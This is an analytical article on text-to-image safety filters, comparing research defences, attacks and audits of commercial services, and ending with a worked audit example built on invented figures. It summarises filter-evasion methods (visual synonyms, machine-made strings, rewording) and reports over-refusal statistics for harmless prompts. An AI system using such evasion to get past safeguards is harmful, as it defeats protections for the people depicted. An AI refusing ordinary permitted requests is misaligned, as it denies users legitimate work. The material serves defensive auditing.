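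Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe AEGIS, a defence that acts inside the image model. It targets what they call visual synonyms, which are prompts that describe a harmless thing that looks like a forbidden one. Such a prompt has a harmless embedding, but as the model removes noise, the model's internal activity comes to resemble its activity for an openly forbidden request. The resemblance is concentrated in about a tenth of the model's attention heads, small units that pass information between the prompt and parts of the picture. The researchers found these heads with a regression that keeps only the most informative measurements, using 60 unsafe and 60 safe prompts per concept.

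During generation, AEGIS compares the output v of each selected head with the output a that the same head gives for a fixed unsafe prompt, the anchor. It then replaces v with

v − α × g × |v| × a/|a|, where g = min(1, max(0, cos(v, a)/β)).

The constant α sets the strength of the push away from the anchor, and g controls when the push applies. Huang and colleagues chose α = 6 and β = 0.01 for nudity. Suppose v has length 10 and a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the anchor. Its component in the anchor's direction is then 5, g = 1, and AEGIS subtracts 60 from that component, leaving −55. If the similarity is zero or negative, v doesn't change. With β = 0.01, g is close to an on-off switch because any similarity above 0.01 triggers the full push, although Huang and colleagues describe g as a gradual control.

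On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the share of visual-synonym prompts that produced forbidden pictures fell from 98% to 3% for nudity and from 65% to 0% for bloody violence. Between 1% and 9% of explicit prompts and machine-made strings still produced forbidden pictures. The researchers had not used either of these kinds of prompt to choose the heads. The visual-synonym test sets are small, with 89 prompts for nudity and 121 for violence, so the 3% nudity figure has a 95% interval of about 1% to 9%.

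AEGIS was less effective on the newer FLUX.1 model, even after the researchers selected new heads for it. Visual synonyms still produced nudity 40% of the time, down from 85% without AEGIS, and violence 26% of the time, down from 58%.

SafeGuider also did worse here than in its own tests: 37% of the visual synonyms for nudity and 11% of those for violence still produced forbidden pictures. It had not been trained on this type of wording, while AEGIS had. Huang and colleagues checked how much that matters by retraining three older methods on visual synonyms. With one of them, ESD, the share of prompts that produced forbidden pictures fell from 80% to 0% for nudity and from 30% to 0% for violence. The other two ended between 0% and 7%. Most of AEGIS's advantage on this wording could therefore come from the training examples.

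The researchers reply that retraining the older methods damages ordinary pictures. Their figures support this for ESD, whose pictures matched harmless prompts slightly less well after retraining. But AdvUnlearn, another of the older methods, improved on both quality measures for nudity. The stronger claim for AEGIS is that it did best at drawing harmless look-alikes, such as someone chopping tomatoes, which a defence against blood can easily get wrong.

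### Why one idea of "unsafe" fails

Many defences represent all forbidden content as one direction, or a small set of directions, in embedding space, which they calculate once and remove from every prompt's embedding. In *Keep It CALM*, Park, Lee and Shim (2026) tested this idea in the text encoder. They wrote 30 phrases for each of seven unsafe categories and measured the share of each phrase embedding's squared length that lies along the chosen directions. For an embedding of (3, 4) and a single direction along the first axis, the share is 3²/(3² + 4²) = 0.36.

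Directions calculated from six unsafe categories covered the seventh far less well than those six, and adding more directions did not close the difference. They should have covered the seventh too if all unsafe phrases had something in common. The unsafe categories had no more in common with one another than unrelated harmless categories did, and less than groups of dog breeds did. By the researchers' measure, describing one category took about 22 directions and describing all seven took about 187.

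Removing that many directions damages harmless prompts. Park and colleagues trained a simple classifier that caught 94.5% of the unsafe phrases it had not seen in training. It wrongly flagged 3.4% of ordinary harmless phrases, but 27.0% of harmless phrases about subjects such as combat sports, medical emergencies and historical wars.

These results favour defences that treat each concept separately and sensitivity maps that have many rows. They do not rule out a single trained classifier, which can learn a much more complicated boundary than a set of straight directions. They also cover only the text encoder, and AEGIS's results suggest that some unsafe meanings become detectable only later, inside the image model.

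The researchers' alternative, CALM, stores pairs of unsafe and harmless phrases. It compares a prompt with both halves of each pair, picks up to three categories in which the prompt is closer to the unsafe half, and moves only the offending words towards the harmless half. It makes a similar correction during the first 30% of the image model's steps. On prompts from Ring-A-Bell, another attack that uses machine-made strings, the share that produced nudity fell from 80% to 8% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but only from 73% to 43% on FLUX.1. Both AEGIS and CALM did much worse on the newer architecture than on the 2022 model that most of these studies use.

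### Prompts that pass and pictures that don't

A reworded prompt that gets past a filter may no longer produce the forbidden picture. Jin and colleagues tested this with a complete pipeline in which GPT-4o-mini checked the prompts and the multi-headed detector checked the pictures. They applied five attacks to 400 harmful prompts and ran the resulting prompts on seven image models. With the two attacks that use a language model to reword requests, DACA and PGJ, 50% to 59% of the prompts passed both checks, but only 2% to 8% produced a harmful picture. Human reviewers confirmed nearly all of these.

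One reason is that the rewording often lost the original request. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, 57% of DACA's prompts passed, but only 30% of the pictures matched the original prompt, and even fewer were harmful. The cautious conclusion is that two imperfect filters, together with the loss of meaning in rewording, stopped at least 92% of these attempts. Providers with similar filters can't assume they would stop the same share of attempts by their own users, who can look at a disappointing picture and try again.

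Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Open Models, Open Risks*, reached a similar conclusion about models shared on Hugging Face. They ran three attacks on more than 200 of them. Automatic detectors substantially overestimated the practical risk, because many of the pictures they flagged no longer matched the request or were visibly broken. The researchers therefore counted only pictures that were unsafe, matched the request and looked plausible.

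By this stricter measure, many models derived from others kept some of their safety even without added filters. Some models with harmless-sounding descriptions were high-risk, and the team reported the worst cases to Hugging Face.

### Comparing success rates

Most of these studies summarise a defence with an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that succeed. They use the term for quite different measurements, as the following pairs show.

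| System and prompts | One result | Another result |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGuider, sexual prompts from Ring-A-Bell | 0.01% of prompts escaped detection (Qi and colleagues) | 22% gave a picture with nudity (Huang and colleagues) |
| SAFREE, sexual prompts from Ring-A-Bell | 28% (Park and colleagues) | 77% (Huang and colleagues) |
| SAFREE, prompts from MMA | 60% (Park and colleagues) | 38% (Huang and colleagues) |
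| SDXL without filters, each study's own prompts | 17% of pictures were toxic (Li and colleagues) | 82% of prompts gave a risky picture (*T2I-RiskyPrompt*) |

The first pair differs because the two studies counted different events. Qi and colleagues state that they count prompts that pass when testing a filter, and unsafe pictures when testing a change to the image model. SafeGuider can be measured both ways because it detects a prompt and then rewrites it. It detected nearly all the Ring-A-Bell prompts, but some of the rewritten versions still produced nudity. In Qi and colleagues' own test of the rewriting, about 18% of the explicit content also remained. The figure for pictures is more relevant to a user or a regulator.

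SAFREE is a defence that shifts a prompt's embedding away from unsafe directions. Both teams tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the same nudity detector, NudeNet, but their results disagree even on which attack SAFREE handles better. The teams may have used different Ring-A-Bell prompts, because Huang and colleagues generated their own. Huang and colleagues also counted a picture as nudity if NudeNet found exposed feet, armpits or a bare belly, so a picture of a clothed person in sandals could count as a successful attack.

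The choice of prompts affects the results at least as much as the choice of detector. T2I-RiskyPrompt kept only prompts that had produced risky pictures on two strong models, which is one reason for SDXL's 82%. It also counted a prompt as risky if either of its two pictures was risky. If each picture independently had a 58% chance of being risky, 1 − 0.42² = 82% of prompts would produce at least one risky picture, so the same model could be reported as 58% per picture or 82% per prompt.

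Huang and colleagues' results depend on the multi-headed detector, which they used to decide which pictures showed violence. In Jin and colleagues' test, this detector caught only 54% of the harmful pictures. It may catch a larger share of violent pictures, but some of the zeros for AEGIS could reflect pictures that it missed.

Qi and colleagues tuned prompts against SafeGuider with full access to its parameters, and at most 1.84% of the prompts both passed the filter and produced nudity. Their percentages fit a set of 218 prompts, so this is about four prompts, with a 95% interval of 0.7% to 4.6%. A better attack might succeed more often, so the figure is a minimum for what a determined attacker could achieve. Ordinary users cannot see the parameters, so for them such a test should give a lower bound on coverage, provided that it includes the kinds of rewording they use.

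That condition is doubtful here. Qi and colleagues added end markers or used a computer search to adjust prompts. Huang and colleagues did something similar with AEGIS, changing only a few embeddings at the end of each prompt, and found a success rate near zero. Neither team had a person or a language model keep rewriting a request in plain sentences until it worked, although SafeGuider had missed the most nudity on requests worded that way.

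## Tests of commercial services from the outside

Users of a commercial service face all its filters at once and learn only whether a picture comes back, whereas researchers who test a filter by itself can see exactly what it caught. Riccio, Curto and Oliver (2024), in *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation*, audited five models as users. They wrote 161 prompts about people, mostly on subjects that carry a stigma, such as illness, childbirth, poverty and extreme political views. They sent each prompt once to three Stability AI models, to Midjourney, and to DALL-E 3 through Microsoft's Image Creator. The services moderated 24.17% of the 805 attempts.

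### Blocks that the published rules did not mention

The models often blocked subjects that their providers' rules did not list. Each of the six health prompts was moderated by at least one model, and four of the five models blocked the prompt for a person with anorexia. Stable Diffusion 3 moderated the most health prompts, although Stability AI's rules did not list health as a forbidden subject. Four models blocked a breastfeeding baby, and four blocked a portrait of a pole dancer, which is a legal job. None blocked an assassin, a smuggler or a mafia boss. It is hard to prove that any of these blocks broke the rules, because every provider banned "shocking" content and could interpret that word to include a disease or a birth.

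DALL-E 3 was the only model to moderate the 13 political portraits. Riccio and colleagues counted a request as moderated if it returned fewer than the usual four pictures. By that standard, DALL-E 3 moderated 12 of the portraits (92%), but in six of those cases the user still got at least one picture, so it fully blocked six (46%). Riccio and colleagues call this moderation consistent with OpenAI's rules, the only ones that listed politics. However, they used the model through Microsoft's service, and Microsoft's rules did not list politics.

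All five models blocked every prompt containing "nude" or a word derived from it, even one describing visitors looking at a nude sculpture in a museum. Fifteen of the 161 prompts contain such a word, and they account for 75 of the roughly 195 moderated attempts. Without them, the overall moderation rate would have been about 16%. When the prompt did not contain the word, Stability AI's models and Midjourney returned some new versions of famous paintings that showed nudity. Their output filters had accepted the nudity, so Riccio and colleagues infer that the prompt filters were matching keywords.

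Names can trigger the same kind of match. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases*, Midjourney returned no image for any prompt containing "Trump", although many other people have that name. In the same test, the tools failed to produce 40 of the requested images, almost all of them for German prompts.

Another pair of prompts in the 2024 audit asked for a seller of the same drug but used different names for the drug, and DALL-E 3 blocked only one of them. This may be a gap in a word list, but each prompt was tried only once, so the difference could also be chance. A service that blocked each prompt at random half the time would treat the two differently in half of all audits. One block in one attempt gives a 95% Wilson interval of 0.21 to 1 for the block rate. Repeating the prompts would have helped, but Midjourney can ban users who keep sending prompts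 it flags.

### Harmless and harmful prompts on the same subjects

Riccio and colleagues could not tell whether a service that blocked a subject would also have blocked a truly harmful request about it. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *OVERT*, tested both. Their dataset has 4,600 harmless prompts that sound risky and 1,785 harmful ones, in nine categories. They built it in five steps:

1. They took harmless prompts that language models tend to refuse from an existing collection, WildGuardMix, and had GPT-4o sort them into categories.
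2. Gemini 2.0 Flash turned these into descriptions of pictures and wrote variations. For violence and discrimination, where the originals were too mild, it wrote new prompts from a template.
3. Gemini then removed the prompts that it judged harmful, and a program removed near-duplicates.
4. Chameleon-7B, an open model, responded to each remaining prompt eight times. The researchers kept the prompts that it refused often enough.
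5. Gemini converted 200 harmless prompts from each category into harmful versions, which went through a similar safety check.

People checked random samples of 100 prompts per category. In every category they agreed with more than 92% of Gemini's "harmless" labels.

Because of the fourth step, the refusal rates for harmless prompts are likely to be far higher than ordinary users would experience, so they are better suited to comparing categories and services. Cheng and colleagues argue that the step biases the prompts only towards what Chameleon refuses, but a phrase that triggers a refusal from Chameleon probably triggers other filters too.

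The researchers sent 200 harmless and about 200 harmful prompts per category to each system. They tested DALL-E 3 through its API, asking it not to rewrite the prompts, and on the ChatGPT website, where they checked 100 prompts per category by hand. They set FLUX1.1-Pro to its strictest level. Each cell below gives the refusal rate for harmless prompts, then the rate for harmful ones.

| Category | Imagen 3 | DALL-E 3, API | DALL-E 3, web | FLUX1.1-Pro |
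|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy (individuals) | 36.0% / 58.5% | 7.5% / 55.0% | 88.0% / 93.0% | 14.5% / 10.0% |
| Privacy (organisations) | 17.5% / 33.3% | 22.0% / 76.8% | 91.0% / 94.0% | 3.0% / 5.1% |
| Copyright | 9.5% / 14.5% | 5.5% / 34.5% | 47.0% / 72.0% | 3.0% / 11.5% |
| Discrimination | 13.0% / 23.2% | 11.0% / 16.0% | 28.0% / 60.0% | 34.5% / 58.8% |
| Self-harm | 18.0% / 54.0% | 9.0% / 74.2% | 10.0% / 57.0% | 35.0% / 92.4% |
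| Sexual content | 68.0% / 100.0% | 34.0% / 98.5% | 36.5% / 100.0% | 62.0% / 99.5% |
| Illegal activities | 48.0% / 58.9% | 42.5% / 48.7% | 74.0% / 67.0% | 72.5% / 58.4% |
| Unethical or unsafe acts | 19.5% / 34.7% | 20.0% / 57.8% | 57.0% / 75.0% | 12.5% / 58.3% |
| Violence | 32.5% / 60.0% | 15.0% / 53.5% | 34.0% / 69.0% | 86.5% / 97.0% |
| Average | 29.1% / 48.6% | 18.5% / 57.2% | 51.7% / 76.3% | 35.9% / 54.6% |

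The fifth system, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, refused 2.0% of harmless prompts and 3.0% of harmful ones. The researchers ran it with Stable Diffusion's output checker, which looks mainly for sexual content. The two rates differed clearly only in that category, where the system refused 7.5% of harmless prompts and 16.5% of harmful ones.

Some refusals of "harmless" prompts may have been correct, because a service's output filter could have stopped a harmful picture that the prompt produced. Three vision-language models voted on whether each returned picture was harmful. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which blocked almost nothing, 10.8% of the harmless prompts led to a picture that the majority judged harmful.

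### A coarse sensitivity map

Subtracting the rate at which a service blocks harmless requests from the rate at which it blocks harmful ones shows how well it separates the two. A perfect service would score 100 points in every category, while one that blocked requests based only on their subject, harmful or not, would score zero.

| Category | Imagen 3 | DALL-E 3, API | DALL-E 3, web | FLUX1.1-Pro |
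|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy (individuals) | 22.5 | 47.5 | 5.0 | −4.5 |
| Privacy (organisations) | 15.8 | 54.8 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Copyright | 5.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 8.5 |
| Discrimination | 10.2 | 5.0 | 32.0 | 24.3 |
| Self-harm | 36.0 | 65.2 | 47.0 | 57.4 |
| Sexual content | 32.0 | 64.5 | 63.5 | 37.5 |
| Illegal activities | 10.9 | 6.2 | −7.0 | −14.1 |
| Unethical or unsafe acts | 15.2 | 37.8 | 18.0 | 45.8 |
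| Violence | 27.5 | 38.5 | 35.0 | 10.5 |

The margin of error is up to ±10 points with 200 prompts of each kind and up to ±14 for the website.

Imagen 3 and the DALL-E 3 API both blocked nearly all harmful sexual prompts, but Imagen 3 scored 32 points and the DALL-E 3 API scored 64.5. Imagen 3 scored lower almost entirely because it refused twice as many harmless prompts, which a test of harmful prompts alone would not have shown.

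DALL-E 3's refusals differed greatly between the API and the website. In the category covering the privacy of individuals, the API refused 7.5% of harmless prompts and the website refused 88%. Cheng and colleagues suspect that OpenAI applied a stricter policy to the general public. The website's chat model could also explain the difference, because it handles each request first and can decline it. In both privacy categories, the website refused around nine in ten prompts, whether harmful or harmless, so it was reacting to the subject rather than to the harmfulness of the request.

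Over-refusal and safety rose together across the systems and broad groups of categories, with a rank correlation of 0.898. Cheng and colleagues describe this as a fundamental trade-off, but the DALL-E 3 API did better than Imagen 3 on both, refusing more harmful prompts and fewer harmless ones on average. Part of the correlation may come from differences between categories, because most services are strict about sexual content and lenient about copyright.

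A low refusal rate does not always mean that harmful pictures got through, because a service can also answer a harmful prompt with a harmless picture. The DALL-E 3 API refused 57.8% of the harmful prompts about unethical or unsafe acts, but 85.4% of its responses were safe. Imagen 3 refused 14.5% of the copyright prompts and responded safely to only 20.5%, so most of its responses in that category were unsafe.

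### Harmless prompts refused more often than harmful ones

Two systems refused more of the harmless prompts about illegal activities than of the harmful ones. In one published pair, a prompt for a video-game scene about drug smuggling was refused, while one describing real smugglers planning a route was accepted. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the refusal mechanisms of both systems may have "critical flaws".

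Sampling error could easily explain the result for the DALL-E 3 website. With 100 prompts of each kind, the difference of 7 points has a standard error of 6.4 points. FLUX1.1-Pro's difference of 14.1 points has a standard error of 4.7, giving a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 23 points. The table of results has 45 pairs of rates, so a large difference will sometimes appear by chance. But if every true difference were zero, a reversal this large would appear somewhere in the table only about 6% of the time. The reversal on FLUX1.1-Pro is therefore probably real, at least for these prompts.

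This result may still have more to do with the prompts than with the filter. Chameleon's refusals helped to select the harmless prompts but not the harmful versions, so the harmless ones may contain more alarming words and images. Cheng and colleagues also attribute FLUX1.1-Pro's refusals to a check on the finished picture. A picture of people standing around a map can look innocent even if the prompt says they are smugglers. Many providers would allow such a picture anyway, as they would a still from a crime film. To test the filter itself, an auditor could write new pairs of prompts in which only the fictional setting changes, and have people judge the resulting pictures without seeing the prompts.

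### Rewriting the harmless prompts

Cheng and colleagues then had Gemini rewrite harmless prompts from two categories to make refusal less likely. Some rewrites added a safe context, such as education, and kept the sensitive terms. Others replaced those terms with neutral ones, which often changed the meaning. People judged that 66.2% of the rewrites about sexual content kept the original meaning, compared with 44.0% of those about illegal activities.

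| Refusals of harmless prompts | Imagen 3 | DALL-E 3, web | FLUX1.1-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, original | 68.0% | 36.5% | 62.0% |
| Sexual content, rewritten | 50.5% | 7.0% | 41.9% |
| Illegal activities, original | 48.0% | 74.0% | 72.5% |
| Illegal activities, rewritten | 2.0% | 3.0% | 46.0% |

The drop in refusals from 74% to 3% on the DALL-E 3 website overstates the effect of wording, because 56% of the rewrites no longer asked for the same thing. But if both measurements cover the same prompts, some of the drop must come from wording alone. Even if the website had refused the originals of all 56 unfaithful rewrites per 100 prompts, it must also have refused at least 18 of the other 44 originals, or 41%. After rewriting, it refused at most 3 of those 44, or 7%. Rewording therefore cut refusals by at least 34 percentage points among the prompts that kept their meaning.

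In the other five combinations of service and category, the loss of meaning could account for the whole drop, so this calculation gives no firm answer. FLUX1.1-Pro's refusals of prompts about illegal activities fell much less than the website's, as we would expect from a filter that checks the picture.

The experiment covers only over-blocking. It shows that a user whose harmless request was refused can often get a picture by rephrasing it, though perhaps not the picture they wanted. Cheng and colleagues did not rewrite harmful prompts, so the results do not show how many more of those would get through if reworded.

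### Names and descriptions in March 2026

Providers have since replaced most of the systems in these two audits. Hoag and colleagues tested newer services in March 2026, with prompts that either named or only described celebrities, fictional characters and logos. The three strictest services each refused about 80% of the prompts with names. A third of all prompts contained a name, so readers can calculate each service's refusal rate for descriptions from its overall rate and its rate for names.

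| Service | All prompts | With the name | Description only (implied) | Rewording gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Titan Image G2 | 50% | 80% | 35% | 45 points |
| Amazon Nova Canvas | 37% | 80% | 16% | 64 points |
| Runway Gen-4 Image | 31% | 80% | 7% | 73 points |

Hoag and colleagues state that these services refused names two to five times as often as descriptions, but the published rates for Runway differ by a factor of about ten. Most of the named prompts that got through were for logos. In the other four categories, the three services refused names almost every time, and adding a long description after the name made no difference. Lists of names would produce this pattern, but so could a classifier that recognises famous names.

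The services must also base refusals on something besides names. Titan Image G2 refused 29% of descriptions of about 30 words and 42% of those of about 60 words, perhaps because longer descriptions identify the subject better. Across all the models, refusals were only 1.2 times as common for the better-known subjects, a smaller difference than the researchers expected. But a language model had proposed the subjects, so even the "less mainstream" ones were famous enough for it to name.

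A rewording gap matters more when the description still produces the subject. When Runway's service received 60-word descriptions of superheroes, 43% of the prompts led to a picture with a recognisable character, brand or celebrity, compared with 2% for descriptions of celebrities. A provider that wanted to narrow the gap should therefore start with superheroes, because it almost always blocks their names but descriptions of them often still work. These percentages are rough, because the model that judged the pictures was right only 68% of the time on a labelled test set.

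### The same prompts on different services

No company's service is stricter than the others on every subject. On the prompts in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Google's Nano Banana 2 withheld about a fifth of the pictures, while OpenAI's GPT Image 2 failed to return an image for only 0.3% of requests. In Datta and colleagues' test on faces, however, an older OpenAI model refused far more often than an older Google one. Ranking the two companies on either set of prompts alone would therefore be misleading.

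GPT Image 2 still blocks some harmless requests. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), a test of AI tools for designing interactive stories, reports that GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for a story about escaping from a mental hospital. Across the tools in that benchmark, some refusals disappeared when the researchers tried again, and others only after they added that the content was fictional.

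Services sometimes block one concept but not a closely related one. In October 2026 The Guardian tested whether chatbots would remove religious head coverings from portraits. ChatGPT and Grok complied, while Gemini did so when the request was worded indirectly (Young, 2026, *ChatGPT and Grok remove hijabs from images in Guardian chatbot tests*). Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) adds that the chatbots refused some requests to remove dresses. Gemini's response suggests that rewording can get past its block. ChatGPT and Grok probably have rules on undressing people that cover nudity but not religious dress, and a longer list of synonyms would not fix that.

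Tests of election images go back further. In 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate tried a list of 40 prompts on four image tools and reported in *Fake Image Factories* that they produced election disinformation in 41% of cases. Greene and colleagues (2025) cite OpenAI's figure that it rejected more than 250,000 requests for pictures of the candidates in the month before the 2024 US election. Calculating a blocking probability would also require the number of requests that OpenAI accepted, which is not given.

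Repeating a test over time is more informative than running it once. In *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) reran the Brennan Center's spring tests on six image generators in October, shortly before the midterm elections. Only one company showed real safety improvements, so a provider's newer system is not necessarily stricter than its old one.

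### When the concept is in the picture

Users who edit a picture can leave the forbidden concept out of their text, because the picture already shows it. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, measured how services respond. They combined each of 660 pictures, half safe and half unsafe, across 11 risk categories, with the same nine instructions. Three instructions were neutral, such as adjusting the brightness, three reduced harm, such as blurring sensitive details, and three asked for something harmful. Because every picture got the same instructions, any difference in block rates between safe and unsafe pictures must come from the pictures. The table gives the share of requests blocked by gemini-2.5-flash-image and gpt-image-1-mini.

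| Picture | Instruction | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Neutral | 10.6% | 6.8% |
| Unsafe | Neutral | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| Safe | Reduces harm | 11.2% | 7.2% |
| Unsafe | Reduces harm | 20.2% | 20.5% |
| Safe | Harmful | 86.9% | 81.5% |
| Unsafe | Harmful | 87.3% | 81.7% |

With a safe picture, replacing a neutral instruction with a harmful one raised the block rate by about 75 percentage points on both services. With a neutral instruction, replacing a safe picture with an unsafe one raised it by only 14 to 16 points, so blocking depended far more on the instruction than on the picture. The services allowed three quarters of the neutral edits to unsafe pictures, but these were not necessarily failures, since brightening a violent photograph may create no new harm, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. The services also blocked a fifth of the attempts to blur or hide unsafe content,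 which is a clearer mistake.

Sexual pictures were the exception, where OpenAI's model allowed 60.4% of edits to safe pictures but 14.8% of edits to unsafe ones. For hate, the rates were similar, at 65.9% for safe pictures and 68.1% for unsafe ones. Yang and colleagues attribute the stricter treatment of unsafe sexual pictures to the long history of nudity detectors. They conclude that filters could check uploaded pictures for other concepts too, although hateful content depends more on context and is harder to recognise.

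A text-moderation service gave two of the harmful instructions the same score, but OpenAI's model refused one every time and the other only 67% of the time. With 660 pictures per instruction, chance cannot explain the difference. Yang and colleagues suspect that a keyword such as "inappropriate" caused it. But the instructions also differed in what they asked for, since one told the model to add unsafe elements and the other to emphasise unsafe content, which a safe picture doesn't contain. Showing that the word was responsible would require a pair of instructions that differ only in that word.

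The choice of pictures also affected over-blocking. Yang and colleagues report that Google's rate of blocked benign edits fell from 14.0% to 3.6% when they tested 200 ordinary photographs. But the 14.0% includes harm-reducing edits to unsafe pictures, which have no counterpart among the ordinary photographs. Without those edits, Google blocked 10.9% of benign edits to safe pictures on risky subjects, compared with 3.6% for ordinary photographs. For OpenAI, the rates were 7.0% and 0.7%.

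A hosted service can block requests that its underlying model would accept. When the researchers ran the open-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen image editor on their own machines, it blocked nothing. Alibaba's hosted service, which builds on the same model, blocked 11.8% of the requests with unsafe pictures and 1.7% of those with safe ones, always with an unexplained error. An auditor who discarded errors as technical faults would have concluded that the hosted service had no filter.

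Such audits are affordable. The 5,940 edits cost $232 and took ten hours on Google's service, and cost $65 and took 29 hours on OpenAI's. At those prices, the 69,000 requests for a full map of 723 concepts would cost about $2,700 on Google's service or $760 on OpenAI's.

Earlier messages in a conversation can also affect whether a request is blocked. *The Violation State* (2026) tested image requests in a chat interface, which refused 116 of 120 requests in "contaminated" conversations and none of 40 in control conversations. It refused a picture of a coffee cup in all 30 contaminated conversations but still answered requests for computer code. The four requests in each conversation are not independent, but the difference is far too large to be chance. An auditor should therefore start a new conversation for every request, because one early refusal could spoil all later results.

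### How people word their requests to Grok

In all these tests, researchers or language models wrote the prompts. Real requests can be studied on the social network X, where people can ask Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, for pictures in public posts. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, collected two million public conversations from February and March 2026 and analysed 50,041 in which Grok had produced a picture. In 1,526 of them (about 3%), a user had asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and Grok had produced one.

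The researchers used a language model to sort these requests into eleven overlapping types. Requests to remove clothing or otherwise increase nudity made up 42%. The rest asked only for other changes to an existing picture, and three quarters of all the conversations combined at least two types. A blocklist of words for nudity would miss many of these requests. Providers also have to allow some of the individual edits, such as a change of outfit, in other pictures. The harm depends on whether the picture shows a real person and on the combined effect of the edits, and a blocklist can't detect either.

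The 42% probably doesn't hold for all abusive requests, because Fontana and colleagues could study only those that Grok fulfilled. X had announced restrictions on such edits in January, before the data begin. Suppose that 80 of 100 abusive requests use explicit wording and 20 are reworded, and that a filter blocks 90% of the explicit requests but only 20% of the reworded ones. Eight explicit and 16 reworded requests then get through, so two thirds of the successful requests are reworded, compared with a fifth of all requests. A provider can use successful requests to find wordings that its list has missed, but it also needs its record of blocked requests to estimate how often people use those wordings.

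Checking the whole conversation catches more, but it also produces wrong flags. The study screened conversations with a language model that had access to both the text and the pictures, and it flagged 2,643 of them. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526, so 42% of the flags were wrong, even though the model had wrongly flagged only about 2% of the other conversations. The reviewer's decisions are uncertain too, since the researchers sometimes disagreed about whether a picture was intimate or showed a real person.

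The 1,526 cases came from 839 people, and the nine most active accounted for a fifth of the cases, so their habits strongly influence which wordings appear common. The provider might have prevented about 300 of these pictures by acting against those nine accounts, without expanding any blocklist.

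## Using the map to audit and improve a filter

A blocking probability of 0.80 can be judged only against a target. Policies list the pictures that users may not request, but they rarely state how many forbidden requests a filter may miss or how many harmless ones it may block. The provider should set both targets before it sees any results, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose targets that the filter already meets.

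The example here is an imaginary service, and all its figures are invented. Its policy forbids pictures of cigarettes, drink-driving, dogfighting and open wounds, except for wounds in medical material. The provider wants to block at least 95% of forbidden requests and at most 2% of harmless requests on the same subjects.

### Comparing the map with the policy

For each concept, an auditor sends 100 explicit requests, 100 reworded ones and 100 harmless ones, such as cigarette trousers, a parked car, two dogs playing and a first-aid poster. Each request describes a different scene. The auditor gets the share of users who reword from the provider's logs.

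| Concept | Explicit, blocked | Reworded, blocked | Share of users who reword | All forbidden requests, blocked | Harmless, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | 98% | 68% | 10% | 95% | 2% |
| Drink-driving | 30% | 20% | 50% | 25% | 1% |
| Dogfighting | 96% | 16% | 20% | 80% | 2% |
| Wounds | 99% | 94% | 20% | 98% | 40% |

The service rarely blocks drink-driving requests, whether explicit or reworded, so a longer list of synonyms would not help. The filter probably has no rule for the combination of a driver and a drink. For dogfighting, the filter blocks 96% of explicit requests and would have passed an audit that used only those, but the rewording gap is 80 percentage points. Wounds would have scored best in an audit of forbidden requests alone, with 98% blocked. The filter reaches that rate partly by blocking the subject in general, and it also blocks 40% of requests for first-aid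 posters and similar images.

The combined rate for cigarettes is exactly on target, but its 95% interval runs from about 92% to 98%, so the true rate could be above or below the target. The provider has to decide in advance whether a result like this passes. For serious content, it makes sense to require that the whole interval lie above the target. The targets for harmless requests are even harder to confirm, since 2 blocks in 100 are compatible with a true rate anywhere between 0.6% and 7%.

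Before counting a prompt that got through as a filter miss, the auditor should check that the picture shows the concept. The auditor can also use matched prompts to confirm that the wounds, not the hospital settings, caused the 40% block rate.

### Ranking the repairs

If people make N forbidden requests a day and the filter blocks each with probability p, the expected number of forbidden pictures that get through is N(1 − p). A ranking by p alone would put drink-driving first, because its 25% is the lowest rate in the table, but it would leave out how many people ask for each kind of picture.

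| Concept | Forbidden requests a day | Missed a day | Severity | Misses × severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | 1,000 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Drink-driving | 40 | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Dogfighting | 200 | 40 | 4 | 160 |
| Wounds | 300 | 6 | 3 | 18 |

The service misses more pictures of smoking than of drink-driving, 50 a day against 30, even though it blocks smoking almost four times as reliably. The severity scores reverse that order, but they are the provider's own judgement of how much harm one picture does, and they look more exact than they are. It is often easier to work out how different the harms must be for the order to change. Drink-driving ranks above smoking if one picture of it is more than 50/30, or about 1.7, times as harmful as one of smoking. Staff may agree on whether it is that much more harmful even if they cannot agree on exact scores.

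Ranking by multiplication fails for the worst content, because enough pictures of cigarettes would outrank a few sexual pictures of children. No provider should accept that, so the worst concepts need a separate queue that is handled first.

The rewording gap is also a poor guide to how much a repair would achieve. Suppose the provider could block reworded requests for each concept at the same rate as explicit ones. For dogfighting, with a gap of 80 points and 40 reworded requests a day, this would prevent 32 misses a day. For cigarettes, the gap is only 30 points, but users send 100 reworded requests a day, so the repair would prevent 30.

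The daily volumes are estimates, because a log records blocks but not misses. If the service correctly blocks B requests a day for a concept, and p is the share of such requests it blocks, the total is about B/p. Ten correct blocks for drink-driving at a rate of 0.25 imply 40 requests. The estimate is unstable at such a low rate. The interval for p runs from 0.19 to 0.31, which puts the misses anywhere between 22 and 43 a day. People can check a random sample of the requests that passed to get a second estimate. An outside auditor can report only the rates and the volumes at which one repair would become more useful than another.

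Over-blocked concepts need a separate ranking. If users send 500 harmless requests about wounds a day, the filter wrongly blocks 200 of them, more than the 126 forbidden requests it misses across all four concepts.

### Choosing a repair

Adding a term to the list is the quickest repair, and it suits misses that have a word in common. Suppose that 25 of the 40 daily dogfighting misses use one unlisted name for the sport, which also appears in 10 harmless requests a day. Adding the name would prevent the 25 misses but also block the 10 harmless requests. The provider can count both in its logs before adding the name. If the name were also an ordinary word that appeared in 500 harmless requests a day, adding it would do far more harm than good.

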